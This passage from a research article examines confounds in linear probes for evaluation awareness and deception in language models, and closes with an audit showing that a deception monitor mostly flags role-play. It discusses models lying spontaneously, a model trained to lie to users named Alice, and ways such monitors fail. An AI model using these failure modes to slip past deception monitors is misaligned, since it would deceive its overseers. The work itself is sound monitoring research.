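The first probe had clearly learned the format. The second may not have learned to recognize evaluation, because the design doesn't vary the source of the text separately from whether it is an evaluation. All the chat messages, rewritten or not, come from one collection of user conversations, and all the evaluation prompts come from test datasets. The conversational test prompts are only the opening lines of dialogues and may contain no sign of a test, so a probe that labels all of them as evaluation may have learned to recognize the dataset.

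Rewriting also introduced a new difference, because the language model that reformatted the chat messages sometimes filled in an answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the first probe flagged only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites, so the answers had hidden part of the format effect.

### Matched pairs and minimal edits

A matched pair is two versions of one example, edited so that only one shows the concept. Averaging the differences in activations within pairs cancels everything the two versions share, including properties that nobody measured, which regression can't adjust for.

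Pairing doesn't cancel the side effects of an edit. If the edits change a nuisance variable by δ on average, the direction is again a + δb. For example, if 30% of the edits that make an answer deceptive also add a role-play cue, and none remove one, the direction is a + 0.3b. Sood notes that edits meant to strengthen a concept may also change length or hedging. More pairs don't help if they all have the same side effect, so Sood recommends varied base texts and careful human editing. Other side effects are hard to avoid. For instance, replacing a true answer with a false one usually also makes the text less likely.

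*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair differ only in wording that suggests evaluation or deployment, and the paper argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. But the wording can itself be a nuisance variable, as Noël (2026) showed in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, paired each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing around identical tasks, and computed a difference in means for each of the 36 pairs.

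Two directions computed from the same pair of framings on different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37, even though some of those pairs shared a framing. Noël's breakdown of the variance implies a cosine of about 0.27 for pairs that share none. A single task was enough to recover a framing's direction almost perfectly, so adding tasks mostly makes the estimate of that wording's effect more precise. The choice of framings also determined whether larger Qwen models appeared more or less aware of evaluation, with the correlation between probe score and model size ranging from −0.99 to +0.94.

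Averaging over framings helps more. In the same breakdown, a direction from one pair of framings has a cosine of about 0.52 with the component shared by all framings, while the average over all 36 combinations has a cosine of about 0.83. The shared component could still include a nuisance signal, for instance if all the evaluation framings sound more formal.

Researchers can also adjust for differences in length or tone within matched pairs. They measure how much each edit changes length or tone, then regress the activation differences on those changes. The intercept estimates the activation difference for an edit that changes neither. This requires the changes in length and tone to vary from pair to pair.

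### Deception that nobody can assign

A researcher can assign an instruction or an incentive to deceive, but not an intention. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. A dataset built from this model could be perfectly balanced, but they think the model is probably giving a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. They compare this to a dog that has learned to whine at the door because it then gets to play in the garden. They suggest distinguishing a reflex from strategic deception by changing what the model believes about its situation and measuring whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

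Probes that detect assigned deception can fail to detect spontaneous deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two Llama models. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for lies that followed an added instruction and between 0.53 and 0.72 for lies told without one. At the threshold used, the detectors flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger. According to the paper, the missed lies are subtle, so the gap may reflect difficulty as well as reliance on the instruction.

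Spontaneous deception is also hard to collect. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* was originally going to cover distortion as well as fabrication and omission, but it was difficult to get the model to distort facts without an instruction. In the same study, a probe trained to tell types of instructed deception apart identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Psychologists who study human lies face a similar trade-off. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) explains that controlled experiments make it easier to verify who lied but may oversimplify lying, while naturalistic studies capture realistic lies with less certain labels.

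Some combinations are incoherent, such as an honest answer from a character defined as a liar, and data from real use are unbalanced. Discarding examples can balance such data, but it wastes information. In the original running example, the rarest kinds have 5 examples each, so a balanced subset would contain only 20 of the 100. Regression on all 100 gives an estimate as precise as one from a balanced dataset of 36.

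### Using both

Even when a researcher balances the prompts, the labels may be unbalanced, because they depend on whether the model lies. Suppose that half the prompts have a persona and half don't, with the same incentives to deceive in each half. If the model lies in 60% of the persona conversations and 20% of the others, 75% of the deceptive answers come with a persona but only 33% of the honest ones do. The difference in means is then a + 0.42b, where b is now the effect of the persona. Regressing on both the label and the persona recovers a, and balancing the prompts makes this easier by producing many honest and deceptive answers both with and without the persona.

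Hollinsworth and colleagues combine assignment and observation in one of their tests. They keep a multiple-choice question only if the model chooses the same answer in all ten neutral attempts. They then add a hint that pressures the model to choose another answer, and they exclude responses that mention an answer key, because that would reveal the label. The ten attempts are evidence of what the model believed before the hint, but the hint could still have persuaded it, in which case its new answer would be honest.

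A sensible approach is to cross the properties researchers can set, such as the persona and the requested length, and then use regression to adjust for the remaining imbalance. Von Klinski and colleagues' training set of disobedient truths is a partial version of the first step.

### Looking for what is stable

A researcher who can neither balance nor measure a confound may still be able to detect it by comparing data from several environments, such as different datasets or prompt styles, if its correlation with the label changes between them.

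Suppose nobody recorded role-play, and it is 80 percentage points more common in deceptive examples than in honest ones in one dataset, but only 20 points more common in another. The differences in means are a + 0.8b = (1.96, 1.28) and a + 0.2b = (1.24, 0.32). Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6b, which points in the direction of role-play. Along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), deceptive and honest examples differ by 0.8 on average in both datasets and role-play has no effect, so this direction makes a stable detector. But a steering vector requires a itself, and the researcher can't tell how much of b to subtract without knowing the 80 and the 20. If role-play were equally overrepresented in both datasets, the subtraction would give zero, and the researcher couldn't find the direction of role-play this way.

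*Do You CARE to Generalize?*, from November 2026, introduces Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE). CARE allows for the possibility that a model represents a concept somewhat differently in each environment. It scores an activation h from environment z as

score = w₀·h + w_z·h + constant,

where w₀ is a direction shared by all environments and w_z is specific to one. Both have length 1, and each w_z is perpendicular to w₀. Training fits them together to predict the label. An optional penalty discourages the shared direction from predicting much better in some environments than in others. The shared direction can be used alone when the environment is unknown.

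The researchers tested CARE on whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, whether a prompt is harmful, and whether a statement is toxic. In the first two tasks, the environment matched the label in 95% of training examples. For instance, most harmful prompts used role-play or similar tricks, while most harmless ones were direct. The tests kept this correlation, removed it or reversed it. Two of the settings gave these accuracies:

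| Task and model | Method | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 (layer 10) | Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| | CARE, shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| Harmful or harmless, Gemma-2B | Difference in means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
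| | CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |

On the first task, the difference in means scored almost the same as a classifier that uses only the environment, which would score 95%, 50% and 5%. CARE, with or without the environment-specific directions, was significantly more accurate than every other method in 28 of 30 comparisons. It was less successful on Qwen2.5-7B, where the shared direction classified only 45 to 52% of prompts correctly in the reversed test.

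The shared direction also transferred to new data. When the toxic statements concerned groups absent from training, it was the most accurate method for 11 of 15 combinations of model layer and target group. On a separate set of 400 harmful and harmless prompts, it reached 79.7% with Gemma, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. For steering, CARE had the strongest effect in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the difference in means had the strongest effect in the other 11.

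One of the paper's checks makes it less clear why the shared direction works. The researchers flipped a random half of the environment labels in the singular-plural task, which makes the recorded environments meaningless. In the reversed test, the shared direction's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 75.0% on Ministral-3B and rose from 83.5% to 88.0% on GPT-2. The paper presents this as robustness to labelling errors, but it also means that the advantage over logistic regression on this task doesn't come from knowing the environments. It may come from another part of the method, such as fixing each direction's length at 1.

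The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, which is to partial out CARE's environments by averaging the differences in means within each one. This is possible because the environments are recorded during training. With 600 examples and a 95% match, the estimate would be noisy because it would depend mostly on about 30 exceptions, but comparing CARE with it would show how much CARE adds.

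### Auditing a deception probe

We can combine the methods so far into an audit. To illustrate, we use the difference-in-means probe from the running example, scaled to length 1, and 1,000 new transcripts with the original mix of prompts and noise of 0.5 per coordinate.

1. **List the nuisance variables and justify each one.** Each should be something that existed before the model deceived, such as the system prompt, persona, topic or requested length. Evasive wording and reviewers' flags don't qualify. If the labels simply record one of these variables, as when every answer to a dishonest instruction counts as deceptive, the data can't support a claim that the probe detects deception.

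2. **Check overlap.** Count the deceptive and honest examples for each combination of nuisance values. Here the counts are 450, 50, 50 and 450. An empty cell counts against any claim about that case. Without honest role-play, for example, nobody can say whether the probe would flag it.

3. **Predict the label from the nuisance variables alone.** Role-play alone gives an AUROC of 0.90, compared with the probe's 0.97. If the two were equal, the probe's AUROC would be no evidence that it detects deception. It's worth trying a classifier that reads only the words, too. On the dataset that Noël examined, word counts alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.993.

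4. **Freeze the probe.** Fix its weights, layer, token position and threshold before scoring the new transcripts. A large drop from the original AUROC, with the same mix of prompts, suggests that the original result came partly from selecting the best of many probes.

5. **Regress the score on the label and the nuisance variables, with cross-fitting.** As before, the unadjusted gap is 2.34, the adjusted one is 0.84 and the effect of role-play is 1.88. An adjusted gap near zero with a narrow interval would count against the probe. So does the large effect of role-play, which moves the score more than deception does.

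6. **Vary the nuisance model.** Repeat the regression with linear models, random forests and boosted trees, and with different folds. The evidence is weak if the effect disappears under a model that predicts the label and the score equally well. With a single yes-or-no variable like role-play, all reasonable models should agree.

7. **Bound the unmeasured confounds.** The robustness value is 39%. The probe is in trouble if a plausible omitted property, judged against the measured ones, could explain the whole effect.

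8. **Test on data where the confound is reversed.** With the proportions of role-play swapped, this probe's AUROC falls to 0.23. Any large fall from the original AUROC counts against a probe, even if the result stays above 0.5.

This probe fails the last step because, as the regression shows, it responds to role-play as well as deception. A monitor that used it would mostly flag role-play. The team could retrain the probe on balanced data or, if they know which conversations are role-play, subtract 1.88 from those conversations' scores.

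### How other audits compare

Sood's checks come earlier, when a researcher has pairs of texts but hasn't yet chosen a direction. They can rule out an unstable direction, but they don't estimate how much of an existing probe's score comes from each nuisance variable.

Noël recommends reporting the score for every framing and comparing it with the score of a direction that contains no information about the concept. To make such a direction, Noël randomly swaps the two labels within each pair before averaging. The comparison matters when researchers report the best result over all layers, because even a meaningless direction then scores above chance. Across four models and two ways of formatting the prompts, directions made this way reached 70 to 116% of the published scores for evaluation awareness. The fourth step of the audit above would benefit from this comparison.

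SIEVE (Safety Indicator Evidence Validation Engine) puts more weight on causation. It first requires a probe to beat a baseline that uses only surface features of the text. It then requires steering evidence that adding the direction produces the behaviour, and ablation evidence that removing the direction reduces it. If evidence is missing, SIEVE gives a weaker verdict. It can't check whether someone chose the probe's layer using the same data that produced the probe's reported score.

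A contaminated direction could pass these tests. The probe in the example beats the role-play baseline, 0.97 to 0.90. If role-play makes the model more likely to lie, adding the direction would increase lying and ablating it would reduce lying, even if the deception component did nothing. Comparing the direction with random ones wouldn't reveal the contamination, but the regression and the reversed test would. Those two can't show whether the model uses the direction, so a probe intended for both detection and steering needs both kinds of audit.
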